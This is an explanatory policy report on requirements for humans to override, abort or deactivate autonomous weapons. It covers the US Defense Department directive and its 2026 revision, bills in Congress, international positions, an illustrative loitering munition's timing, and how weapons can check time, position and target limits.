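# Human override and disengagement requirements for autonomous weapons

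## Autonomous weapons and the ways of stopping one

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Engaging a target means using force against it. This definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, and other definitions are similar. A June 2026 draft text from the UN expert group on these weapons covers systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by the human operating them, as the international lawyer Aurel Sari reports in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

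An autonomous weapon can cause what the Department of Defense calls an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The possible causes it lists include coding errors, badly designed controls, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations. Once the operator has handed over the choice of target, preventing the harm depends on someone noticing the error and stopping the weapon before impact, and weapons vary widely in whether they allow this.

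### Three classes of weapon

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Most of today's precision-guided missiles are semi-autonomous. Sari gives the example of the HARM, an American missile that homes on radar emissions. The crew choose a particular enemy radar as the target and fire at it, and the missile then steers itself there by following the radar's signal.

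The Harpy, built by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), also attacks radars. It is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to dive into. IAI advertises that the people launching it need not know where any radar is. The munition flies to an area its operators set in advance, searches for emissions, compares them with a library of hostile radar signatures, and attacks anything that matches without a person confirming the target. *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), an IAI sales brochure, calls the weapon "fully autonomous", which looks right under the American definition. Although a HARM and a Harpy might well hit the same radar, a person selects the specific radar for the HARM but only the kind of radar for the Harpy.

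Under the American definitions, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at one tank formation, and the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. The definitions leave open whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks, and whether it is still semi-autonomous if it does.

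Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, which means they select and engage targets by themselves, but an operator can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The usual example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that ships carry as a last defence against missiles. The US Navy's public fact file, *MK 15* (2021), says the gun performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. A human normally controls it directly. When more threats come in than a person can follow, the operator switches on an automatic mode, according to Michael Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), which also says the Navy has used the Phalanx against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. The British government disputed this classification in 2018, arguing that the Phalanx detects targets by parameters a controller has set and therefore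 does not really select them.

The words "before unacceptable damage" in that definition mean that a weapon belongs to the class only if it can be stopped quickly enough. A weapon whose stop button takes effect too late is still an autonomous weapon, but it does not meet the definition.

The hardware also doesn't determine whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. The American manufacturer Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", meaning a supervisor who can step in. But according to a 2023 account by its chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator still decides whether to engage or abort each time the drone identifies a potential target. Militaries have thus reportedly used the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon, though it could plausibly run as an autonomous one. The difference matters for stopping an attack because an autonomous Altius would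 go ahead unless its supervisor intervened, whereas a semi-autonomous one attacks only if its operator decides to engage.

### What is in use

The older systems are ordinary military equipment. The US Navy first installed the Phalanx in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. IAI lists several air forces as operating the Harpy. These weapons look for targets that stand out from their surroundings, such as a radar that is transmitting or a missile flying at a ship. Newer systems use cameras and trained software to pick out vehicles or people, and the record of their use in Ukraine is less clear.

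Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, as able to find, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukrainian forces intercepted one that October, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. A captured airframe is better evidence of what a weapon can do than of how it has been used. In August 2026, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* relayed an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024. However, more than a dozen people interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* said that no drone could yet navigate, detect, select and strike all in one package.

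The sources agree more on how widely these weapons are used. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones in large numbers as of early June 2025. Amy McAuliffe wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (September 2026) that both sides had fielded semi-autonomous drones but that fully autonomous ones did not yet dominate the battlefield, though she thought hundreds or thousands of them were plausible within a few years. The United States is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, with initial capability due by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

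Much of the push for autonomy comes from jamming, which cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that can finish the attack alone no longer needs the link, but the same link carries any command to stop.

### From activation to impact

Military doctrine divides the engagement of a fleeting target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Sari argues that autonomous weapons take over only the later steps, since people have already decided what kind of target is worth attacking. For a loitering munition searching for one type of vehicle, the sequence runs roughly as follows.

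1. Before launch, people set the authorised domain: the area, time, targets and conditions within which the weapon may use force. Calling the attack off at this point costs nothing.
2. The operator activates and launches the munition, and it flies to its area. If the design includes a command link and the link works, the operator can turn it round or end the flight.
3. The munition searches. Its sensors collect data and its software compares them with the stored target profile. The operator's commands still work as before, and nobody is yet under attack. Built-in rules can also act here, for instance by ending the flight at the boundary of the area or when the time runs out.
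4. The software finds a match and the munition commits to it. In Sari's analysis the match stands in for the validation and approval that a human targeting staff would otherwise give. A semi-autonomous design puts the operator's consent at this step. A supervised one gives the operator a chance to object.
5. The munition dives. The operator, or a built-in rule, can now only abort: pull up, steer for empty ground, or make the warhead safe. These options close one after another. An aircraft two seconds from the ground may have no room to climb away while its fuze still has time to disarm.
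6. It hits. Nothing can stop this engagement any longer, though an operator who has understood the error can still halt other munitions running the same software.

Some weapons switch from human to automatic control partway through a flight. According to Just Security, operators of early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, largely flew it themselves and gave up control only at the final dive. A weapon that steers itself in the dive can still be designed to accept a command to break off, so whether it steers itself and whether an operator can abort the attack are separate questions.

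The Phalanx goes through the same steps, but it can be stopped partway through an engagement or between engagements. At the US Navy's figures of 4,500 rounds a minute and a magazine of 1,550, the gun could fire continuously for about twenty seconds, and stopping it halfway through would leave half the rounds unfired. The gun also stays in place after each engagement, so someone can switch it off before the next. A munition that dives on a vehicle does its damage all at once and destroys itself in its first attack, so any stop has to come before it hits.

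### Override, abort, deactivation and self-termination

"Stopping" a weapon can mean four different things, and a requirement that does not specify which is hard to test.

An override is a human command that replaces or cancels what the weapon would otherwise do. It need not stop the weapon; an operator who sends a munition to search a different road has overridden it. An abort ends one engagement that has begun, and the weapon may continue operating afterwards. Deactivation, or disengagement of the system, switches off the weapon or its ability to use force. Self-termination is the weapon ending its own engagement or operation under a built-in rule, without a human command. These terms overlap. An operator who orders an abort also overrides the weapon, and a weapon that breaks off an attack under a built-in rule both aborts and self-terminates.

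An abort alone can stop an attack only briefly. Suppose a munition's software classifies a farm lorry as a military truck, and the operator aborts the attack. The munition climbs and resumes its search. Its software will probably misclassify the lorry again, and the munition may dive at it again unless the operator also sends new instructions or deactivates the weapon.

Deactivation is more final, and it is more hazardous for an airborne munition than for a ship's gun, which stays in place when switched off. A munition with its engine off comes down somewhere, with its fuel and possibly its explosive. Deactivating it therefore has to include making the warhead safe first, then bringing the munition down where the wreck will do little damage.

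Real and proposed weapons can have one of these functions without the others. GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, an older page from a US Defense Department website, lists "cease fire" among the functions the gun performs automatically, right after kill assessment. This is self-termination of an engagement, which needs no operator. But a rule that ends firing when the target is destroyed does not protect a friendly aircraft that the gun has mistaken for a missile. Only a person or a different kind of rule could stop that engagement.

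The Altius is the opposite case. As Anduril's chief executive described it, a human refusal is enough to prevent an attack. Strictly, a refusal before the drone commits is not an abort, because no engagement has begun. Being able to refuse at that point does not show that the operator could also break off a dive two seconds later.

Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the American directive, imagines a weapon that nobody can stop after launch. A crew fires an air-to-air missile where communications do not work. The missile switches on its seeker, uses image-recognition software to find an aircraft and steers into it. In his view, the commander who authorised force and the operator who fired have already exercised human judgment. A designer could build in a timer that destroys the missile if it finds no target within a minute. The missile would then have self-termination, but not override,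 abort by command or deactivation.

In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone raid on airfields deep inside Russia, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its path after losing the radio signal, pick out targets by computer vision and detonate on impact. Humans could stop a drone only while the radio link held. After that, only an onboard rule could have called it off, and such a rule covers only the conditions its author included. For example, a rule that ends the flight outside a permitted area would not prevent an attack on a school bus inside that area.

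### An illustrative munition

Arguments about stopping a weapon depend on distances and seconds, so a specific example is useful. In this example, a commander has authorised a loitering munition to attack one class of vehicle, inside a square five kilometres on a side, for 30 minutes. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe an actual weapon.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Authorised area | 5 km by 5 km |
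| Authorised time | 30 minutes |
| Authorised targets | one class of vehicle |
| Cruising speed | 50 m/s |
| Position error | 30 m |
| Final dive, from commitment to impact | 10 s |
| Detecting that something is wrong | 1 s |
| Human decision to stop | 6 s |
| Sending and carrying out the command | 1 s |

The position error is how far the munition's real position may be from the one its navigation system computes. The decision time is the time an operator needs to receive an alert, work out what it means and choose to act. Thirty minutes is a modest allowance compared with the Harpy missions of up to nine hours listed on a vendor's page, Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*.

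This munition is autonomous under the American definition because the commander has approved a class of vehicle rather than a particular vehicle or formation. An operator watches it over a data link and can order it to stop. Whether that makes it operator-supervised depends on the timing in the last four rows of the table. Detecting, deciding and commanding take eight seconds and have to fit within a ten-second dive.

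## What governments require

The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires every autonomous weapon to stay within limits that people have set, but it requires that a person be able to break off an attack only for weapons classed as operator-supervised. The example munition would probably fall in that class, since an operator has just enough time to stop it during its dive. If its maker left out the data link, senior officials could still approve it under the directive. In June 2026 the White House ordered a revision of the directive, and members of Congress tried to write stricter terms into law.

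### Directive 3000.09

The directive is internal Department of Defense policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The current text, issued in January 2023, binds the armed services, the combatant commands and the defence agencies. It applies to guided munitions that select targets automatically, but not to mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

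As a general standard, the directive requires that a weapon's design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", but it does not define "appropriate". Judgment also differs from control during the attack. A commander who studies an area, approves a class of target and sets a time limit has exercised judgment before the munition is launched.

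The rule closest to a general stop requirement is that a weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame, a geographic area and any other relevant constraints, consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement "or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Designers can choose either option, so a weapon with no radio link can comply by terminating the engagement itself.

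If the example munition, which has 30 minutes of authorised time, commits to a ten-second dive at 29 minutes and 55 seconds, it will hit five seconds late. To comply, its software must either refuse new dives in the last ten seconds or get an operator's consent to exceed the limit. But the time and area limits would not stop the munition from diving on a farm lorry inside the area in the twelfth minute because it had misclassified the lorry as a military truck. One could argue that "other relevant constraints" include the authorised class of target. Even then, a built-in rule works only on a breach that the software can detect, and here the software would have classified the lorry as a valid target.

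A separate paragraph covers the operator's controls. They must be readily understandable to trained operators, show which actions the person performs and which the machine does, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. The paragraph sets no reaction time and does not specify when during a flight the procedures must work. Read generously, it requires that operators be able to deactivate the weapon for as long as it is in use, but a procedure that works only on the launch rail would meet its literal terms.

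A further provision covers only weapons with AI capabilities. The directive incorporates five ethical principles that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020, and one of them, "governable", comes closest to a general power to switch a weapon off. Designers must provide the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and "the ability to disengage or ...". Read literally, this would seem to rule out Horowitz's unstoppable air-to-air missile, although he thinks it leaves enough room for human judgment. However, "deployed systems" could mean either individual weapons or the whole stock of a weapon in service. The second reading is compatible with Horowitz's position, because it requires only that the department can switch off or withdraw the remaining missiles after one misbehaves, not that anyone can stop the first missile before it hits something.

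The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon is much more exact. The operator must be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon fails. But this condition only defines the class, and the directive does not require autonomous weapons to be operator-supervised.

The department gives developers a reason to build operator-supervised weapons by exempting some of them from the special senior review, which shortens the approval process. To qualify, a weapon must engage only materiel (equipment, not people) and must defend an installation with personnel, a crewed platform, or a deployed uncrewed vehicle. The Phalanx on a crewed warship qualifies. The department also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, as well as autonomous weapons, such as jammers, that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel.

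Any other autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless an earlier approval already covers it. The reviewers verify that the weapon stays within its limits and, if it can't, ends the engagement or gets operator input. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they need evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour found later. The review criteria include clear deactivation procedures, but not an operator's ability to stop the weapon in flight. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

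A glossary definition partly explains this reticence. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", and explicitly excludes achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging anything. The department did not want its developers to build a weapon that broke off at every doubtful signal, because it would be safe but useless.

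### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in November 2012 and made administrative changes to it in 2017. The 2023 version keeps much of the earlier wording.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time frame | Time frame, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
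| If the weapon cannot keep to them | Terminate, or seek operator input | Terminate, or obtain operator input |
| Effect of testing and training | "Will ensure" this result | Provide "sufficient confidence" of it |
| Feedback to the operator | Traceable | Transparent |
| Deactivation | Clear procedures | Clear procedures |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not engage targets that no operator has selected | No equivalent clause |
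| Supervised defensive weapons that skip senior review | May not select humans as targets | May engage only materiel |
| AI principles | None | Five, including "governable" |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot remove the legal review | Contains no such exception |

Adding a geographic limit to a time limit matters most for weapons that search for targets. The example munition flies at 50 metres a second, so it can cover 90 kilometres in half an hour. With only a time limit, it could attack a vehicle in a town that the commander had never looked at.

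Replacing "seek" with "obtain" closes a small loophole. Read literally, the 2012 text allowed a weapon to request instructions, receive none and carry on. Changing "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" weakens the requirement, but the new wording is probably more realistic, since no test programme can cover every situation a weapon will meet.

The 2012 clause on lost communications covered semi-autonomous weapons on board uncrewed platforms or integrated with them. It required designers to ensure that, if communications failed or degraded, the weapon would not select and engage targets that no authorised operator had already chosen. The 2023 text has no such clause, but the practical loss is limited. A drone with a mode for picking its own targets after the link fails, for example because of jamming, is an autonomous weapon in that mode, so it needs the senior review. The old clause also had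 limits, since the same kind of review could approve a weapon that did not meet it, and it never applied to autonomous weapons such as the example munition.

The department did drop an explicit instruction to design for a lost communications link. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its makers intend it to do, whereas the 2012 clause covered what the weapon would do if the link failed, regardless of their intent. Whether a weapon should stop searching for targets when it loses contact is a separate design question.

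Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 forbids autonomous weapons that target people. Both require senior review of such weapons. The 2012 version did not allow the legal review to be waived, even for an urgent need. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, but a separate duty still requires the armed services to review the legality of every weapon they acquire.

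When the new text came out, Horowitz told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense. That seems right for the rules on stopping a weapon. The limits became somewhat tighter, one safeguard was dropped, and the governable principle added an obligation whose scope is unclear.

### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security still treated the update as pending. The 2023 provisions remain in force until a reissued directive replaces them.

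The memorandum has no clause on aborting attacks. The new directive must be consistent with a general policy that all AI in national security be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The attached definition describes controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". This is looser than the governable principle, which names disengagement and deactivation. Corrective action would include changes made after an attack, such as reprogramming a munition that had hit the wrong vehicle.

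The same policy requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer could therefore build an off switch into a weapon but could not keep the ability to use it. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. The chain of command would also hold the power to stop a weapon.

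A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to object to the pace. He worried about a revision that would speed up fielding, compress testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment over the use of force. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if it did any of these.

### Bills in Congress

On 8 June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, in the U.S. Senate. The bill would write much of the directive's language into law for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets. It is stricter than the directive in several places.

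Its limits cover a designated set of targets, a time and an area. The attack on the farm lorry would therefore clearly breach them, although the munition would still need some way of detecting the breach. A weapon that cannot keep within the limits must terminate the engagement until both an operator and a commander have evaluated what went wrong and recommended changes. The directive would also let the weapon get an operator's input and carry on, but that option is not available here. A loitering munition with twenty minutes of fuel left cannot wait for such an evaluation, so in practice its mission would be over.

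Operators would need clear procedures to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions". They would also need feedback in or near real time, including on the quality of the data the weapon relies on. A munition that transmits nothing after launch could hardly meet that requirement. But the bill sets no deadline for a stop command to take effect.

The HALO Act would also bring back the rule on lost communications and extend it to autonomous weapons. If an uncrewed weapon's communications fail or degrade, it may not choose and attack any single target, specific group, or general class or type of target that an authorised operator has not already selected. The effect on the example munition is unclear, because its commander chose a class of vehicle but no particular vehicle. On a strict reading, it could not attack any vehicle that nobody had individually selected, so it would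 have to stop searching as soon as the link failed. If selecting the class is enough, it could continue for the full 30 minutes. The phrase about general classes makes this looser reading possible, and a court or a Pentagon lawyer would have to settle the point.

Supervised defensive weapons would keep their exemption from senior review unless the area they can fire into includes densely populated places or essential civilian infrastructure. In that case, the reviewers would have to certify that the weapon can tell military targets from civilians in cluttered surroundings.

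The Senate Armed Services Committee took a different text into its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of this text to a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. By its account, covered systems would have to:

- allow supervision by human operators
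- include methods for intervention or termination
- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- supply adequate monitoring data to the people in control
- keep records of target selection data and logic

If these conditions apply to every autonomous weapon, they extend to the whole category a requirement that the directive places only on the operator-supervised class. An air-to-air missile with no link to an operator might then not comply, depending on what counts as a method of termination, since a self-destruct timer is arguably one. Manual control is harder to provide. It makes sense for an uncrewed boat, but a person cannot usefully take over a small munition two seconds before impact.

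According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's draft largely endorses the Pentagon's adoption of lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Senator Mark Kelly contributed another provision. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes it as a guarantee that humans keep authority over lethal force. Such authority is compatible with a weapon that nobody can recall, provided that a responsible person decided to launch it.

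The U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) went onto the Senate calendar on 15 June. A Senate committee advanced the bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The House version separately ordered updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons. Congress was still considering safeguards in late October, according to Price's *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (2026).

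The House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the defence bill on 8 December 2026, as Smith reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), did not yet have a number. Its first two titles, on procurement and on research and testing, include sections on standards for autonomous defences against small drones and on "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed surface vessels. No section heading in those two titles mentions human intervention or termination. The Senate committee's text may have been dropped, or it may be in a later title.

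### Britain, the UN talks and the Red Cross

Britain's Ministry of Defence, unlike the Pentagon, has no separate directive for autonomous weapons. It covers them in a general rulebook for military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, issued in November 2024. The rulebook puts into practice the ethical principles of the ministry's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. That paper requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This may mean supervision in real time or control through operating limits that people set in advance. A munition with firm limits but no abort link could therefore satisfy the British policy, as it could the American one.

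International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Its expert group works by consensus, so one state can block a text. In a 2023 report the group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits resemble those in the American directive. The group then received a mandate to draft elements of an instrument, binding or not, and to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. That work produced the June 2026 draft text.

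The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, proposed more in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons. It recommended that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For all others, it recommended limits on targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use, together with effective human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation". The requirement that intervention be "timely" would apply to all permitted autonomous weapons and is similar to a condition that the American directive applies to only one class.

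In a 2018 position paper, China listed five characteristics of the weapons that the talks should address, including that nobody can terminate the weapon once it has started. In 2022 it used similar characteristics to describe unacceptable weapons, and described acceptable ones as weapons that humans can suspend at any time. The wording suggests that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable. If so, a weapon with a working off switch would not be in that category, whatever other problems it has. Many weapons fit neither of the 2022 descriptions.

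Russia has opposed a new treaty. Its delegations have argued that existing humanitarian law is enough and that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

### Flexible wording or binding rules

One argument for flexible wording is that the weapons differ so much. A ship's crew can switch off a Phalanx between engagements and use it again later. A missile fired into heavy jamming may be unable to receive an abort command, so a rule that every weapon must accept one would ban it, even where the crew had good reason to fire and only enemy aircraft were in the area. A universal rule might also push designers to add radio links that an enemy could exploit. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" lets reviewers ask for a live abort in one weapon and strict limits in another. A policy document is also easier to correct than a statute when the technology changes, and a treaty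 is the hardest of the three to correct.

Critics reply that the flexibility mostly benefits the department that has to comply. The Arms Control Association points out that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition, which makes it difficult to show that any weapon falls short. The safeguards are also easy to remove. A single presidential memorandum ordered a rewrite within three months, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* therefore called for robust guardrails in the defence bill, where a later administration could not remove them without Congress.

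The diversity of autonomous weapons is a good argument against requiring the same mechanism in all of them, but a much weaker one against a single duty that can be met in several ways. Legislators could require every autonomous weapon to have some tested means of preventing an attack outside its authorised domain, and let the designer choose between a live abort, a timer and a boundary. The directive's rule on limits already has roughly this form. A weapon could still attack a mistaken target inside the boundary, and a timer does nothing to prevent that. A legislature would have to decide whether to accept this risk in weapons without a communications link, or to keep such weapons out of places where civilians are likely to be.

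The HALO Act would have the force of law, but its "clear procedures" for termination are about as vague as those in the directive. The most precise wording on human intervention is the Department of Defense's definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which is in the directive and therefore binds the department as internal policy but is not law. An engineer can turn the deadline in that definition into a number of seconds for a given weapon, whereas "methods for intervention or termination" does not specify how fast those methods must work.

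## Authorised limits and how a breach is detected

The timing for the example munition allows one second to detect a fault. That is more than enough for some faults, since an onboard clock shows almost instantly that the authorised 30 minutes have run out. But if the software mistakes a farm lorry for a military truck, no instrument on the munition can reveal the error. It may go unnoticed until impact, in which case nobody would have a reason to send the abort command, even if the command works.

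### Permitted states and measured states

The authorised domain, *D*, is the set of all states the commander permits. A state is a list of the facts that matter at one moment. For the munition, these include the time since activation, the point where it would hit, the class of object it is aiming at and whether civilians are nearby. The weapon is within the commander's limits as long as the true state, *x*, belongs to *D*, and a breach begins when *x* leaves *D*.

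Writing out the set shows what "a five-kilometre square" leaves unspecified, such as whether the limit applies to the munition's position or to its point of impact. A munition circling 100 metres inside the boundary can dive on a vehicle 100 metres outside it. The American directive limits where engagements take place, so the point of impact has to lie inside the square, and checking only the munition's position would miss the breach.

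The Department of Defense has a related term, "operating state", which is a variable or vector describing the system's status, such as whether it is searching or diving. After a software change, testers must look for new operating states and examine how the weapon behaves in each. An authorised domain is broader because it also has to describe the ground, the target and the people around it.

The weapon cannot observe *x* directly. Its sensors and software produce a measured state, *m*, and the weapon can only check whether *m* is in the domain *D*. If *x* is outside *D* while *m* is inside, the weapon breaks its limits and nothing on board shows it. The opposite error produces a false alarm.

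Designers can allow for the gap between a munition's real and computed positions. In the example, that gap may be 30 metres, so the software can treat the boundary as 30 metres further in on every side. This shrinks the usable square to 4,940 metres a side and reduces its area by about 2.4%. The margin works if 30 metres is the largest possible error. If the navigation system stays within 30 metres only 95% of the time, some breaches will still go undetected.

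A limit on target class cannot include a safety margin in metres, as a geographic limit can. The nearest equivalent is to attack only when the software's confidence score for a classification, such as "military truck", is high. This helps only if the score is lower when the classification is wrong.

### Which limits a machine can check

| Limit | What the weapon can measure | How the check fails |
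|---|---|---|
| Time | Its own clock | Someone loads the wrong limit |
| Position | Satellite and inertial navigation | The position or the stored boundary is wrong |
| Target class | Similarity to stored or learned examples | Lookalikes, new surroundings, vehicles missing from the examples |
| Presence of civilians | People and vehicles in view | People are indoors, or their status is not visible |
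| Commander's intent | Nothing directly | The written limits leave something out |

Measuring elapsed time is nearly a solved problem. A quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million is off by less than a twentieth of a second after half an hour. Position is harder to measure, but it is still a physical quantity that several instruments can measure independently.

Machine checking becomes doubtful when the limit concerns target class. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested software that identifies vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images, which show the ground at night and through cloud. On MSTAR, a standard collection of images of ten military vehicles, a modern neural network got 99.1% right. Shaya then blanked out the centre of every image, including the vehicle, and retrained the network. It still got 73.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing,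 because it could tell the vehicles apart by the ground they stood on.

Shaya repeated the test on a newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, which has 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of terrain. A network trained on two simple scenes scored 96.8% on held-out images from those scenes and 22.8% on three cluttered scenes it had not seen. Showing it only the vehicle raised its score on the cluttered scenes to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors. Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those used in training. It averaged 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle and 26% at 45 degrees.

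In the result closest to the farm lorry case, Shaya found that giving the network images of most vehicle types from the test angle made it worse at identifying the few types left out. At a 45-degree gap, it identified only 9.0% of the images of the missing types, compared with 22.4% when no type had images from that angle. It mistook most of them for types it had been given.

These percentages show that a 99% score within one collection of images is poor evidence of accuracy in a new town. They do not predict any particular weapon's accuracy, because telling 40 similar civilian vehicles apart is harder than telling a tank from a bus, and many munitions use cameras instead of radar.

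Limits based on the presence of civilians are even harder for a weapon to check. A camera may pick out people in the open, but it cannot see a family inside a house, and whether a person is a lawful target depends on their role and conduct, which may not be visible. Designers can partly avoid this problem by basing the limit on position, such as a 300-metre exclusion zone around every school on the map. The weapon can check that limit reliably, but the zone does not protect a school that has moved to a building not marked as one, such as a church hall.

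No sensor measures intent, so the weapon can only compare its measurements with limits set before launch. If the enemy crew surrenders or a ceasefire begins while the munition is in the air, those limits are out of date, and someone has to transmit the change to the weapon.

### The scattered formation

Just Security's case of the scattered tank formation tests the definition well because the target changes after launch. The aerial sighting of the tanks is already 20 minutes old when the swarm takes off. The question is whether the authorised domain still contains any of the tanks once they have split up.

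Whether a swarm may attack tanks that have dispersed depends on how the commander described the target. If the limit is a formation, defined as at least five tanks within 500 metres of one another, no lone tank qualifies and the swarm has nothing left to attack. If the limit is a list of particular tanks, each one remains a permitted target wherever it drives, but the swarm must establish that a tank it finds is on the list. At 30 kilometres an hour a tank covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so unless something tracked it the whole way, the tank the swarm finds could belong to another unit.

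The commander could also have authorised the swarm to find and attack any tank in the area, but it would then count as an autonomous weapon and normally need senior review.

The directive classes even homing missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, if their crews follow procedures that maximise the chance that only selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Crews can plausibly achieve this when the targets are tanks in tight formation in open country, but once the tanks scatter into woods and villages, the seeker may find many other kinds of vehicle.

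The commander may have wanted the tanks destroyed even if they hid, or may have wanted only to stop an advance, which the scattering has already done. The drones cannot measure anything that would distinguish the two aims. Just Security suggests that pursuing single tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original target, and says it is unclear who would answer for an unlawful attack. The more defensible reading is that single tanks fall outside the domain unless the commander included them before launch and the swarm can identify them. If either condition is unmet, the directive's general rule is that the swarm must break off or get an operator's input.

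The commander still has to make that decision, but the set definition requires someone to choose between a formation, a list and a class before launch. Checking a formation means counting tanks and measuring the gaps between them, checking a list means keeping an unbroken track, and checking a class means matching an image.

### Checking position

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the system is still within stated limits. The most mature kind checks a geofence, a spatial boundary that the system is programmed not to cross. A keep-in geofence surrounds the permitted area, and a keep-out geofence surrounds a forbidden area, such as an airport. The example munition could use both, with the five-kilometre square as the outer limit and exclusion zones inside it.

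*Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) includes code for a geofence check on an autonomous aircraft that must stay inside a four-cornered area. The inputs are latitude, longitude, height, speed in three directions, and the navigation system's estimate of its own horizontal and vertical accuracy. The code sets one threshold for distance to the boundary and another, 5.0 (presumably seconds), for the time left before reaching it. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes a similar monitor that calculates where the aircraft's line of flight meets the boundary, finds the shortest distance to each side, and estimates the time until a breach.

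If the example munition flies straight at its boundary at 50 metres a second, a five-second threshold triggers an alert 250 metres from the boundary, or 280 metres after allowing for the 30-metre position error. A time threshold is better than a fixed distance here because the alert comes further from the boundary when the aircraft is flying faster.

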